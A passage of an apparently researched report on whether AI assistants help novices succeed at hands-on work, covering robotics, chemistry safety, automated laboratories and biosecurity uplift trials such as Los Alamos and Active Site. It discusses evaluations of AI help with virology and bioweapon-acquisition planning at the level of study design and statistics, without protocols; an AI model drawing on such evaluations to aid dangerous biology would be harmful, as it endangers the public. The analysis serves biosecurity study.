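| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

Opus 4.7, which was not trained specifically for robotics, was more than 18 times as fast as the people who had worked with its predecessor. Much of its code worked the first time. In the repeated-attempts formula, this means the chance of success on a single attempt had risen close to 1, so more attempts made little difference. On tasks like these, better advice seems to have mattered much more than lowering the cost of a failed attempt.

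The model still could not get the ball back to the grass. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball in roughly the right direction, but with poor control. The employees had returned the ball using the manufacturer's controller after some practice, because they could see it drifting off course and correct the robot's next movement. Ilie and colleagues remark that people are good at such adjustments, at least after learning from some mistakes.

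The cost of failure can't explain why this task was so much harder than the others. A failed push is obvious immediately, and somebody only has to put the ball back. The hard part was controlling a moving object closely enough, and writing a program to do that takes different knowledge from doing it by hand. A researcher with more robotics experience than the original volunteers did write a program that fetched the ball. Ilie and colleagues think Claude could very likely do so too with more time and better supporting software.

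The second phase measured what Opus 4.7 could do alone, so it can't show how much the model would help a novice. A beginner could now get a working connection to a robot in minutes and spend the rest of the day practising with the ball. But they would have skipped the failed attempts to connect, and might not know how to fix the connection if it broke. The same could happen in automated laboratories, where a machine carries out the attempts and a person may see only the results.

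## Chemistry: dangerous failures and automated laboratories

A chemist whose reaction fails usually loses some materials and a few hours or days of work, but some failures injure people. Novice chemists therefore have more reason than novice programmers to want good advice before they start. One chemistry journal has an unusual record of how often careful written instructions fail.

### Procedures that experts can't always repeat

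Since its launch in 1921, the journal *Organic Syntheses* has published procedures only after independent chemists have repeated them. Members of its editorial board check submissions in their own laboratories, where graduate students and postdoctoral researchers often do the work. The journal's *Instructions for Authors* requires authors to carry out every reaction at least twice before submitting it, and to describe it in much more detail than other journals expect. The checkers must then complete at least two successful runs of each step. The checkers' yield, the share of the possible product that they obtain, should generally be no more than about 5% below the authors' yield.

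*Reproducibility in Chemical Research* (Bergman and Danheiser, 2016) reports that the journal rejected 7.5% of submissions from 2010 to 2016 because the checkers could not reproduce the reported results closely enough. Danheiser, the journal's editor-in-chief, had earlier put the rate at about 12% for 1982 to 2005 and 3% to 5% more recently, according to Depth-First's *Solving Organic Chemistry's Oldest Problem* (2013).

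These authors knew that someone would check their work, and the checkers could ask them for help. Bergman and Danheiser believe that most reproducibility problems in chemistry involve results that the original chemists did obtain. In such cases, the result probably depended on something nobody had written down, such as a trace impurity in one supplier's product. An AI assistant could have suggested conditions to vary, but a chemist would still have had to test them.

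The 7.5% rejection rate probably understates how often first attempts fail, because checkers can try again and frequently have to modify a procedure before it works. But a rejected procedure may still produce the right substance, only less of it than reported, and a beginner might be delighted with that result. Bergman and Danheiser say that complete failures to repeat published chemistry are rare.

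Most journals don't repeat the experiments they publish, and Danheiser told Chemistry World that most chemists would find the 7.5% figure "frightening" because of what it implies about those journals. Some chemists also report only their best yield. A language model trained on their papers could give beginners an unrealistic idea of a normal yield, and a beginner who was doing reasonably well might then conclude that they had failed and give up.

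Chemists check expensive procedures less. *Organic Syntheses* generally refuses to check a reaction if any one ingredient costs more than $500 per run, and Danheiser says that specialised equipment makes independent checks difficult in other fields. Long procedures are also hard to repeat. If each of ten steps works 90% of the time, the whole sequence works on the first try only 35% of the time, and a failure at the last step wastes the work of the previous nine. The chemist Derek Lowe told *Chemistry World* that other chemists never fully repeat most long syntheses of natural products.

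Written advice may therefore be least reliable where failures cost most. If AI assistance helped novices less with expensive reactions, the cost of failure and the less reliable advice would both be plausible reasons.

### An accident at Texas Tech

In January 2010, a chemistry graduate student at Texas Tech University lost three fingers when a compound he was handling detonated. The explosion also burned his hands and face and injured one of his eyes. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, examined the student's training and supervision as well as his own decisions in its case study, *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*.

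The fifth-year student was not new to chemistry, but he had joined the project only about a year earlier and had never done this kind of work before. He prepared by reading published research and received no formal training in the dangers of the work. Most of the department's graduate students had not taken the university's optional general safety class. For most, the only safety instruction was a 1991 video meant for undergraduates, which they were shown when they became teaching assistants. The Board thinks general training would probably not have prevented the accident and recommends training and written procedures specific to each line of research.

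The two professors in charge had set a strict limit on how much of the compound anyone should make. They told some students in person and assumed that senior students would tell the newcomers, but none of the students the investigators interviewed knew that the limit was strict. The injured student and a first-year student he was mentoring wanted enough for all their tests and worried that separate batches would differ. They decided to make a single batch much larger than usual, which was far more dangerous than making several small ones.

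They had also learned from small batches that a simple precaution kept the compound safe, and assumed it would work for a large one. Hogarth and colleagues would call this a wicked learning environment, because feedback that was accurate for small batches misled them about large ones.

An AI assistant might have warned the students about larger batches even without knowing the professors' limit, but only if they had mentioned their plan. The Board found the same weakness in the human supervision. No rule required students to consult a professor before changing an experiment, so their safety depended on recognising when they needed advice. A chatbot that waits for questions also relies on its user to recognise this, and beginners are the least able to tell which changes are dangerous.

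Advice can also discourage people from thinking about danger. The Board quotes two chemistry educators, Hill and Finster, who argue that undergraduates get used to following experiments that someone else has already made safe, and so "get trained not to think as much about safety". An assistant that writes a complete, safe procedure could have the same effect on a beginner, who might later change the procedure without considering whether it is still safe.

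About three years before the explosion, the same research groups had two near misses. In one, a student's reaction started making loud bangs, and another student's advice made it worse. The student running the reaction fled. The lesson reported to investigators was that she should have stayed to inform the emergency services. The Board thought the groups could have learned more, since nobody had assessed the danger beforehand and no policy had prompted her to ask a professor. In the other near miss, a student confused two units and made far too much material. A professor discovered the mistake by asking about the amount at a group meeting, and divided up the material to make it safer. The student who was later injured saw this exchange.

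In a dangerous field, a near miss may be the closest thing to a harmless failure, because it can reveal the cause of an accident before anyone gets hurt. But some students in these groups heard about the earlier incidents only after the explosion, and the student who had seen one of them still made too large a batch. In 2014, the university set up an online system for reporting near misses, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary* (2015). An AI assistant with access to such reports could mention a relevant one when someone planned a similar experiment, which would help people who didn't know what to ask.

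The accident also kept other people from making attempts, because laboratories in the same research programme stopped this kind of work for about four months at Texas Tech and up to ten months at other universities. Someone learning alone would not normally interrupt strangers' work this way, but would also have no colleague to notice a mistake.

The case study can't show how often poor supervision leads to an injury. By 2011 the Board had gathered preliminary information on 120 accidents in university laboratories over about a decade, but no national system counted them, and laboratories with the same habits may go years without an accident. The investigators also knew the outcome, which makes missed warnings look more obvious than they were at the time.

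### AI in teaching laboratories

We know of no public randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners carry out practical chemistry, although one may exist. Chemistry teachers have mostly studied the use of AI for the reading and writing that accompany an experiment.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) summarises several of these studies. West and Franz found that AI-generated laboratory reports were weakest on the details of the particular experiment and on interpreting its data, both of which a person needs to diagnose a failure. Sevryugina and Vargas had students check AI-generated references, and only about half were real and correctly cited. Newer models may well do better.

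Mulvey, Ogawa and colleagues let first-year students use ChatGPT to analyse data from an established experiment, and reported that this did not appear to harm the students' performance. In *How AI Helped My Students Understand Procedures and Summarize Information*, students used AI at an earlier stage, to understand the general methods behind their procedures and interpret safety sheets, which reportedly improved their comprehension and preparedness. Neither result shows that a student would handle the equipment better or notice when a reaction was going wrong.

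*Supporting Undergraduate Students’ Learning in Practical Chemistry Courses through AI-Supported Experimental Design* describes a course that comes closer to testing AI at the bench. Students used a chatbot to write a laboratory manual for analysing real samples, then carried out its procedures by hand, so they could discover where it was wrong or incomplete. To measure uplift, a teacher would also need a similar class that wrote its manual without AI.

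Randomised trials are feasible in other practical subjects. Contractor and Reyes describe one at Wuhan University that assigned 187 dental students to a week of training in operative skills, using either instructional videos alone or the same videos plus ChatGPT-3.5. Chemistry teachers could run a similar trial with a harmless technique and record each student's first attempt separately from later ones.

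Without such trials, nobody knows whether AI helps a beginner's first reaction succeed or helps them understand why it failed. The effect on safety is also unknown. An assistant might prevent accidents by warning people, or cause more of them by persuading people to try things they would otherwise avoid. Serious accidents, and perhaps even near misses, are too rare for an ordinary trial to measure this effect. If one session in 100 led to a near miss and an assistant halved that rate, a trial would need about 4,700 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

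A teaching laboratory might also make AI look less useful than it is. Teachers choose experiments that nearly always work and stay nearby to help, so an assistant that was good at diagnosing failures would have few to diagnose.

### Machines that carry out the attempts

If the consequences of failure are the main obstacle, a laboratory could have a machine make the attempts that might fail. Researchers have tested several versions of this idea, with people doing anywhere from most of the physical work to none of it.

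In OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 designed experiments to improve a standard method of copying DNA, and human scientists carried them out using a harmless test system. For one stage of the method, GPT-5 suggested eight to ten variations at a time, the scientists tried them and uploaded the results, and GPT-5 used the best results to plan the next batch. The scientists tested 44 variations over five rounds, and each experiment took a day or two.

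Many of the improvements shrank when the scientists retested the top eight variations. They had measured each variation only once in the initial tests, and choosing the best of 44 single measurements favours lucky results. OpenAI notes that one lucky result could also carry similar ideas into later rounds. The feedback was fast and numerical, but GPT-5 was sometimes learning from chance. Measuring every variation three times would have reduced this problem, but the scientists could then have tested only a third as many for the same amount of work.

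One variation from the fifth round did hold up, and made its stage of the method 2.6 times as efficient. For the other stage, GPT-5 proposed 13 changes in a single round, with no results to learn from, and the best produced a 36-fold improvement. Together, the two changes made the method 79 times as efficient. Testing many ideas once therefore contributed much more of the gain than learning over repeated rounds. The comparison is imperfect because one stage may have had more room for improvement.

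OpenAI's partners also built a robot that could follow written instructions, and compared it with people. One of GPT-5's early variations on the standard method outperformed it 2.39-fold when people carried it out and 2.13-fold when the robot did. But with either method, the robot produced only about a tenth as many successful copies as people did. OpenAI suggests that the robot may have lacked some of the precision and subtlety of manual handling. A robot could therefore be good enough to find the better of two methods but not to make much of the product.

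An automated laboratory can run so many more tests than people can that one failure hardly matters. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes a project in which OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used a fully automated laboratory to make protein more cheaply. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in two months, or about 600 a day, and cut the cost by about 40% compared with an earlier benchmark.

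Speed doesn't help if an automated laboratory records a failure as a success. A 2023 paper reported that the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which combines robots with an AI agent, had made dozens of new materials within days. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, the paper was later corrected after outside researchers questioned the results. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) warns more generally of contamination, mixed-up samples and equipment that slowly drifts out of adjustment. A person at the bench might see some of these problems, but an automated system will miss any that its sensors don't record.

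AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, goes further by letting a user request an experiment in ordinary language. Its designers described it in *Nature* in November 2026. AI agents search the literature, plan the experiment, write code for the instruments and revise the plan based on the results. In one demonstration, the laboratory stored a digital message in DNA and read it back correctly. This took 11,382 hardware operations, according to the Chinese news report *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026). If one operation in 10,000 went wrong and nobody could repair the damage, only about a third of runs that long would succeed.

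Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still did much of the work that makes such runs possible. They built and configured the laboratory, prepared the chemicals, replenished supplies, interpreted some of the results and dealt with a few equipment failures. A user without these skills would still rely on people who had them. The demonstrations used only DNA and related molecules, not living cells or animals, and the researchers did not measure how much AutoDNA would help a novice.

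AutoDNA runs the agents' code in a simulation before using the instruments, which can catch mistakes such as taking a measurement before the sample is in place. As with the chip designers in Thomke's research, this moves some failures to a setting where they have almost no consequences. The simulation can't reveal that a chemical has degraded unless it includes that possibility.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the description of an exercise in a fully simulated laboratory from the system card, OpenAI's document on the model's abilities and risks. An outside group, Sequitur Research, asked GPT-6.2 Astra to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design tests to check its own results. The task would have taken several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to operate instruments, handle samples and recover from experimental mistakes without guidance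 once a run had begun.

The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, and its mistakes may not have resembled real ones. It also had no human user, so it measured only the model's ability. OpenAI says it has not yet set a threshold for concern.

### Who pays for failures, and who learns from them

Automation shifts the cost of a failed attempt to other people more than it removes it. The laboratory's owner buys the equipment and replaces the materials, and its technicians make the repairs. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports Stanford data scientist James Zou's view that existing automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. A user may notice none of this and see a failed experiment only as a delay. The user is also safer, because a machine can handle hazardous material while everyone stays out of the room.

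None of these projects tested what a user learned. In OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5, the scientists who carried out the reactions were in the best position to learn from failures, and they were already trained. A user of a fully automated laboratory could learn a good deal about which ideas work, especially if the system showed them its failed attempts as well as its final result. Many senior scientists direct experiments without doing the physical work, but they generally spent years at the bench first, which helps them recognise a result that looks wrong.

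The evidence from software suggests that some users would learn very little, because an automated laboratory lets them hand over the physical work as well as the diagnosis. A novice might therefore achieve far more with such a laboratory but become no better at working without it.

In a comment on AutoDNA that Turner quotes, synthetic biologist Julius Lucks worries that people who set up an automated experiment "can't keep track of it". Lucks was arguing for human oversight, but staying involved would also give users a chance to learn.

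### More ideas than experiments

Few scientists have a laboratory like AutoDNA, and AI has helped the rest generate ideas much more than it has helped them run experiments. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Yet more of them said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown (41%) than said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as carrying out experiments and collecting data.

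According to Codreanu, 46% of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

These are the scientists' own estimates, and the developers in METR's study were badly wrong about how much time AI saved them. Hall notes that the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. A backlog can also grow because a grant has ended or a technician has left. Still, the pattern fits what scientists ask chatbots to do. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages.

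A beginner whose reaction has failed faces a small version of this backlog. A chatbot can list ten possible causes in seconds, but the beginner may need a separate attempt to test each one. If the causes are equally likely and each test takes two days, finding the right one takes 11 days on average. An assistant that put the right cause at the top of the list half the time would cut the average to seven days. That would be a substantial benefit, but a programmer with ten possible causes of a bug could test them all in a morning.

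## Biology with few or no attempts: written tests and small laboratory studies

A beginner in chemistry can find out whether a chatbot's suggestion works by trying it, even if each try takes two days. Many studies of AI and novices in biology ask people to answer questions at a computer instead of attempting the work. Researchers can run these tests quickly and safely, and AI has helped novices much more on them than in laboratories.

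### Eight sets of questions

In February 2026, Zhang, Knight and colleagues published *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Six sets contained 206 written questions in total, on subjects such as interpreting scientific figures and troubleshooting experiments. The other two contained longer exercises for people who could program.

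The ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions over two months. They alternated between working with and without AI, so the researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions. The 47 technical participants typically did one long exercise each, and the researchers randomly decided who could use AI.

Without AI, participants could search the web but had to avoid Google's AI summaries. With AI, they could consult several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and check one against another. They had plenty of time. Four of the written sets allowed up to an hour and a half per question, and the other two allowed four and six hours. The programming tasks allowed five hours each, and a virology exercise allowed 13 hours.

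AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a risk ratio of about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe the assisted novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). It compares the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

The two measures differ much more when success is common. An increase from 50% to 80% also gives an odds ratio of about 4, but a risk ratio of only 1.6. Anyone comparing this study with a laboratory trial that reports risk ratios should first convert one measure to the other.

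Accuracy was low partly because of strict marking. In three of the written sets, each question listed several statements, and people had to identify exactly which were true to score. Someone guessing at random would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement one right about one time in a thousand. The researchers also measured how close each answer came to the correct one, and people's answers were closer with AI on all three sets.

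The gains were large on the questions that most resembled laboratory problems. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. On a test about practical work with human pathogens, they scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it.

Even those gains might not be enough for someone with only one attempt. Suppose an experiment depends on three decisions, each as hard as a question on the second test, and getting one right doesn't make the others easier. Novices with AI would get all three right about 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for novices without it. The risk ratio would be over 60, but about 93% of the novices with AI would still fail.

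### Novices and experts

Novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert results. On the virology test, for example, novices with AI scored 27.7% and experts scored 22.2%. The exception was a molecular biology test, on which experts scored 32.5% and novices with AI scored 25.3%.

But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on these tests. The results show that a novice with AI and plenty of time can outscore an expert who has much less time. Nobody tested the experts with another hour or with AI.

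Models working alone often scored higher than novices who could consult them. On the molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2%, almost twice the novices' score. The novices must have rejected or misunderstood much correct advice. Most of them tried to verify what the models told them, and about half were unsure how to interpret differences between models' answers.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that novices can't recognise bad advice, and these results suggest that they have trouble recognising good advice too. In a laboratory, an experiment might show which of two conflicting answers was right. A test without experiments could therefore understate how much an assistant would help someone who can try both. It could also overstate the help, because people taking the test don't have to carry out the answers they choose.

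On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult short-answer questions, novices with AI assistance scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. However, a few participants had found some of the exam's questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on this test early.

### Advice without feedback

Participants submitted their best guess and a confidence rating every half hour until time ran out or they felt they were no longer making progress. The procedure did not include telling them whether a guess was right, so someone could submit three different answers to a question without learning that the first two were wrong.

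The written sets measured the benefit of advice alone, with no failures for an assistant to diagnose. They are like the soldering example with one attempt, except that participants did no hands-on work. The programming exercises may have been different, because people who can run their code get error messages.

Extra time still helped the people with AI, whose scores rose over the session on most sets, while the scores of people without it barely changed. A person can keep asking a chatbot questions or have it criticise a draft without first having an experiment fail. But that criticism relies on information the chatbot already has, whereas an experiment can reveal a problem that neither the chatbot nor the novice had identified.

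When Zhang and colleagues asked participants what kind of help had been most useful, 35% chose explanations of concepts, 25% chose finding information, and only 12% chose spotting errors. The researchers suspect that correcting errors mattered more than these answers suggest, because a language model used to label participants' written responses found many more major corrections among those with AI. But the model also labelled 22% of people working without AI as having met AI refusals, though they should not have had access to AI. The participants' own answers may be more reliable, though people don't always know what helped them.

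Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. When those with AI said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without it. Overconfidence does little harm in a written test, but in a laboratory, a person who is certain of a wrong answer may use up their only materials on it or skip a small trial run that would have exposed the mistake.

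On one set, the long virology exercise, AI provided no measurable benefit. Participants scored 53% with AI and 58% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The organisers had given everyone the main research paper they needed, so people without AI did not have to search for it. Like the syntax hints in Shen and Tamkin's programming study, the paper may have supplied much of what AI would otherwise have added.

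However, only about 15 people did the virology exercise, and its instructions accidentally omitted a required part. Ten novices supplied all the answers in the written tasks, and most questions went to just two of them. Some participants had already tested language models, so they may have been better at using them than an ordinary beginner. Most of those doing the written tasks were staff paid by the hour with no bonus for correct answers, so those without AI may have had less reason to persist with questions they found hopeless.

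Earlier trials were smaller still, some with only eight to ten participants, according to Zhang and colleagues. They describe trials in which Anthropic tested whether Claude helped novices plan how to acquire biological weapons. The gains from using Claude contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. A company may reasonably act on such a result before anyone knows whether the plans would work, but the trials can't show how often a novice would carry out a plan successfully.

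### Two attempts at Los Alamos

In the harmless bacterial task at Los Alamos National Laboratory, novices could fail at most twice. Romero-Severson and colleagues randomly divided ten volunteers into two groups of five. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use ChatGPT running OpenAI's o1 model. The laboratory supplied the equipment and materials.

On the first attempt, one of the five people in the control arm and three of the five with AI completed all three days, a risk ratio of 3.0. The paper reports that after two attempts, three of the five in the control arm and four of the five with AI had finished, which reduces the ratio to 1.3.

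The paper's text is inconsistent, though. It says that only one more control participant succeeded on the second attempt, which would make the total two of five and the risk ratio 2.0. Individual participants' results explain the discrepancy. Two more controls completed every stage, but the final laboratory test detected the intended protein in only one of their samples. The count of two therefore includes only controls with a confirmed product, while the count of four assisted participants includes one whose sample failed the test.

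Comparing like with like gives these results:

| Outcome | Control arm | With AI | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3.0 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1.3 |
| Confirmed product on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2.0 |
| Confirmed product within two attempts | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.5 |

The ratio falls on either measure, as it would if the assistant mainly gave good advice beforehand. But the sample is tiny. If AI made no difference and the same four people would have finished on their first attempt in either group, random assignment would still have split them at least this unevenly about half the time.

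After two attempts, seven people had finished, four in one group and three in the other, which is the closest possible split of an odd number. The five people with a confirmed product were also split as evenly as possible, three to two. If one fewer control had finished, the risk ratio for finishing would have been 2.0 instead of 1.3.

Most of the first-attempt failures happened on the second day. All five people with AI and four of the five controls passed the first day. Three of the five people with AI passed the second day, compared with one of the four remaining controls. Everyone who reached the third day completed it. The assistant's apparent advantage therefore came mainly from the second day, and its size depended on the results of two or three people.

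### Help from an expert

The second attempts can't show whether ChatGPT diagnosed failures well, because a human expert was also helping. When participants could not continue, the expert briefly advised them on how to approach the second attempt. The expert also offered help to people who got stuck along the way, for example by suggesting how to word another question to ChatGPT.

This help may have reduced the difference between the groups. If attempts were independent, first-attempt success rates of 20% and 60% would rise to 36% and 84% after a second attempt, giving a risk ratio of 2.3. In fact, half of those who had failed in each group finished on their second attempt (two of four controls and one of two assisted participants). The observed ratio was therefore lower, perhaps because people without AI had more to gain from talking to an expert.

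For their second attempt, two controls appear to have resumed on the second day instead of starting again. This was a sensible use of volunteers' time, but it makes a second attempt easier than repeating everything would be.

Romero-Severson and colleagues say the results are consistent with uplift but too few to establish it. They also thought the task was too easy to distinguish the groups well, since most people without AI eventually completed it. However, the expert's help makes the task's real difficulty hard to judge. They drew on these problems in their advice for designing later trials.

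The final test also exposed failures that the participants couldn't see. One person in each group passed every check during the three days but had no confirmed product at the end. The rules allowed a second attempt only to people who had failed during those days, so the assisted one never got it. Neither a chatbot nor an expert can diagnose a failure that nobody has noticed, and a beginner without the final test might have kept believing that the work had succeeded.

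Volunteers could check some of the bad advice for themselves. While designing the study, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could use a camera and speak. It frequently told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none, and the researchers report that such mistakes about the equipment caused substantial confusion. Wrong advice about handling the bacteria, by contrast, might have had no visible effect until the next morning.

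The o1 version seemed to solve the red-button problem, but participants said its answers were often too detailed and slowed them down. More information before an attempt can therefore hinder people, especially those who don't yet know which details matter.

### The UK AI Security Institute's findings

The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, has studied both written tasks and laboratory work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, includes an experiment in which people without scientific training wrote plans for a virology procedure. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those with AI as for those with only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9).

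The institute's odds ratio of 4.7 is close to the 4.16 in Zhang and colleagues' study, but the institute did not report the underlying success rates. If 10% of the people without AI wrote a feasible plan, that odds ratio would mean that about 34% of those with AI did, more than three times the rate without AI. The ratio between the two rates would be much lower if success without AI was common.

The institute scores AI-written plans on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means that something essential is missing. It also tested selected plans in a laboratory to check the scores' accuracy. This makes the scale more credible, but a plan that works for the institute's scientists may not work for the beginner who asked for it.

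Models do especially well on written troubleshooting questions. Experts scored 44% on the UK AI Security Institute's biology set, and the best models scored almost 90% higher in relative terms, which would be a score of about 83%. Zhang and colleagues mention that the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the virology test.

Questions that ask why an experiment failed are the closest a written test comes to measuring diagnosis. But the person who writes the question has already noticed the failure and chosen which observations to include, and a beginner at the bench would have to do both alone.

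Photographs could help with this. The institute asked models what had gone wrong in pictures of the kind a beginner might send, such as a dish of bacteria or the reading on an instrument. In mid-2025, models outscored experts on these questions for the first time. A photograph can contain evidence that the beginner didn't think to mention, though it won't show that two clear liquids have been swapped. The beginner also has to photograph the right thing, which may be difficult if the mistake happened the day before.

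The institute reports that novices with a language model can succeed at difficult tasks in real laboratories. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the institute gives no success rates or results for a comparison group. At Los Alamos, three of the five people without AI completed every stage within two attempts, so success with an assistant does not by itself show uplift.

The UK AI Security Institute also found that novices who interacted more with the model during an experiment were more likely to succeed. This may be because AI helps people correct mistakes as they work, but it may also be because motivated people both ask more questions and work more carefully, or because people whose experiments fail early have less time to ask anything. Shen and Tamkin's results with programmers suggest that even if frequent questions did help people succeed, they may not have helped them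 learn.

These findings date from December 2025, when the institute said it hoped to publish more of its laboratory research. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) still cited them in October 2026, along with the institute's warning that results from controlled tests may not carry over to real work. Newer models probably give better advice, but novices' success rate would also depend on how many attempts they had and whether anyone helped them between attempts.

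## Biology with unlimited attempts: the 153-person Active Site trial

Novices at Los Alamos had at most two attempts at their task, but those in the Active Site trial could try theirs as often as they liked for eight weeks. People with AI models were still no more likely to complete the main sequence of tasks than people without them, though unlimited attempts should have helped if assistants teach beginners mainly by explaining their failures. The overall result doesn't show the large differences in how often people tried each task. Many of the failures began with a wrong choice made at a computer.

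The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Participants came to the laboratory five days a week for 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in total. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Most participants were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological science. On a 30-point survey of laboratory experience, both groups averaged five or less.

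Participants attempted five tasks. The first, a warm-up, was measuring small volumes of liquid accurately with a pipette. The next three, the "core" tasks, were cell culture, molecular cloning (joining pieces of DNA) and producing a harmless virus. The last was measuring the amount of RNA, a molecule related to DNA, in a sample. The core tasks need skills similar to those for building a virus from its genetic sequence, so biosecurity researchers wanted to know how novices would do. But all five were proxy tasks and did not combine into a single working procedure.

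The instructions gave only the objective of each task, so participants had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could read online forums but not post on them, and the network blocked email and messaging. Unlike at Los Alamos, no expert helped participants between attempts, so the trial gives a cleaner comparison of people with and without AI.

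The scientists who scored the work did not know who had used AI. Participants submitted samples under code names, and two couriers who did not score them mixed the groups' samples together. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning their group assignment. The AI group used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind without the safety filters that might have blocked some biology questions. Four people in the control group later admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

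### Free attempts that still took time

Active Site supplied the laboratory, materials, and trained safety officers. It paid participants by the hour, so they earned the same rate while repeating a failed task.

The trial could not eliminate waiting, partly because cells take time to grow. The cell-culture task required participants to keep cells healthy through three consecutive rounds of growth, so a mistake in the third round could waste all the time spent on the first two. Someone whose cells died on a Friday afternoon could not start again until Monday. In the cloning task, participants could submit DNA for checking every day but had to wait up to 24 hours for the results.

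Participants also had to divide the same 39 sessions among the tasks, because they could work on several at once. Another attempt at cloning left less time for cell culture, so time limited the number of attempts even though no rule did.

A beginner working alone would have to find and pay for materials and set up a laboratory, which participants in the trial did not have to do. Hong and colleagues warn that their results don't show whether novices could do either, or complete a whole project. However, participants could not study the tasks outside their sessions, while a determined beginner could read about what went wrong between attempts.

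### What the trial found

The main measure was whether people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the control group (6.6%).

| Task | Control arm | With AI | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 |
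| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The P value for the core tasks was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about three times in four. But the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI reducing the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

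Cell culture came closest to a significant result (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% with AI, 62.5% without) and statistically significant (P = 0.025). That comparison is less reliable because people who were struggling may have been more likely to stop coming. The researchers also tested only for a benefit from AI, which roughly halves the P value compared with a test that also allows for harm, and they did not adjust for testing several tasks. The cell culture result is the trial's best evidence of uplift, though it isn't strong.

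After the main analysis, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and that the probability that AI helps at all is about 86%. A modest benefit is most likely, and a very large one is unlikely.

People with AI also tended to get further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed every step except the final step of cloning. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reaches the fifth step must have passed the first four, so an early lead carries over to later steps. The researchers estimated the probability that AI helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

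Results were less uniform for the intermediate goals the researchers had set before the trial. In cell culture, 75% of the AI group reached the goal, compared with 65% of the control group. In RNA measurement, 18% of the AI group did, compared with 9% of the control group. In virus production, the figure was 13% for both groups. None of the differences was statistically significant.

More than half of the people in the control arm, who had neither a mentor nor AI, managed cell culture within eight weeks. Biologists usually learn this task from a mentor, and it is supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. The result supports Jia and colleagues' claim that people can learn much routine laboratory technique without a teacher. It doesn't show that the other tasks are as easy to learn, since fewer than one person in five completed any of the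 last three.

### What forecasters expected

The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast what share of each group would complete the core tasks. The forecasters included biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions.

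| | Control arm | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

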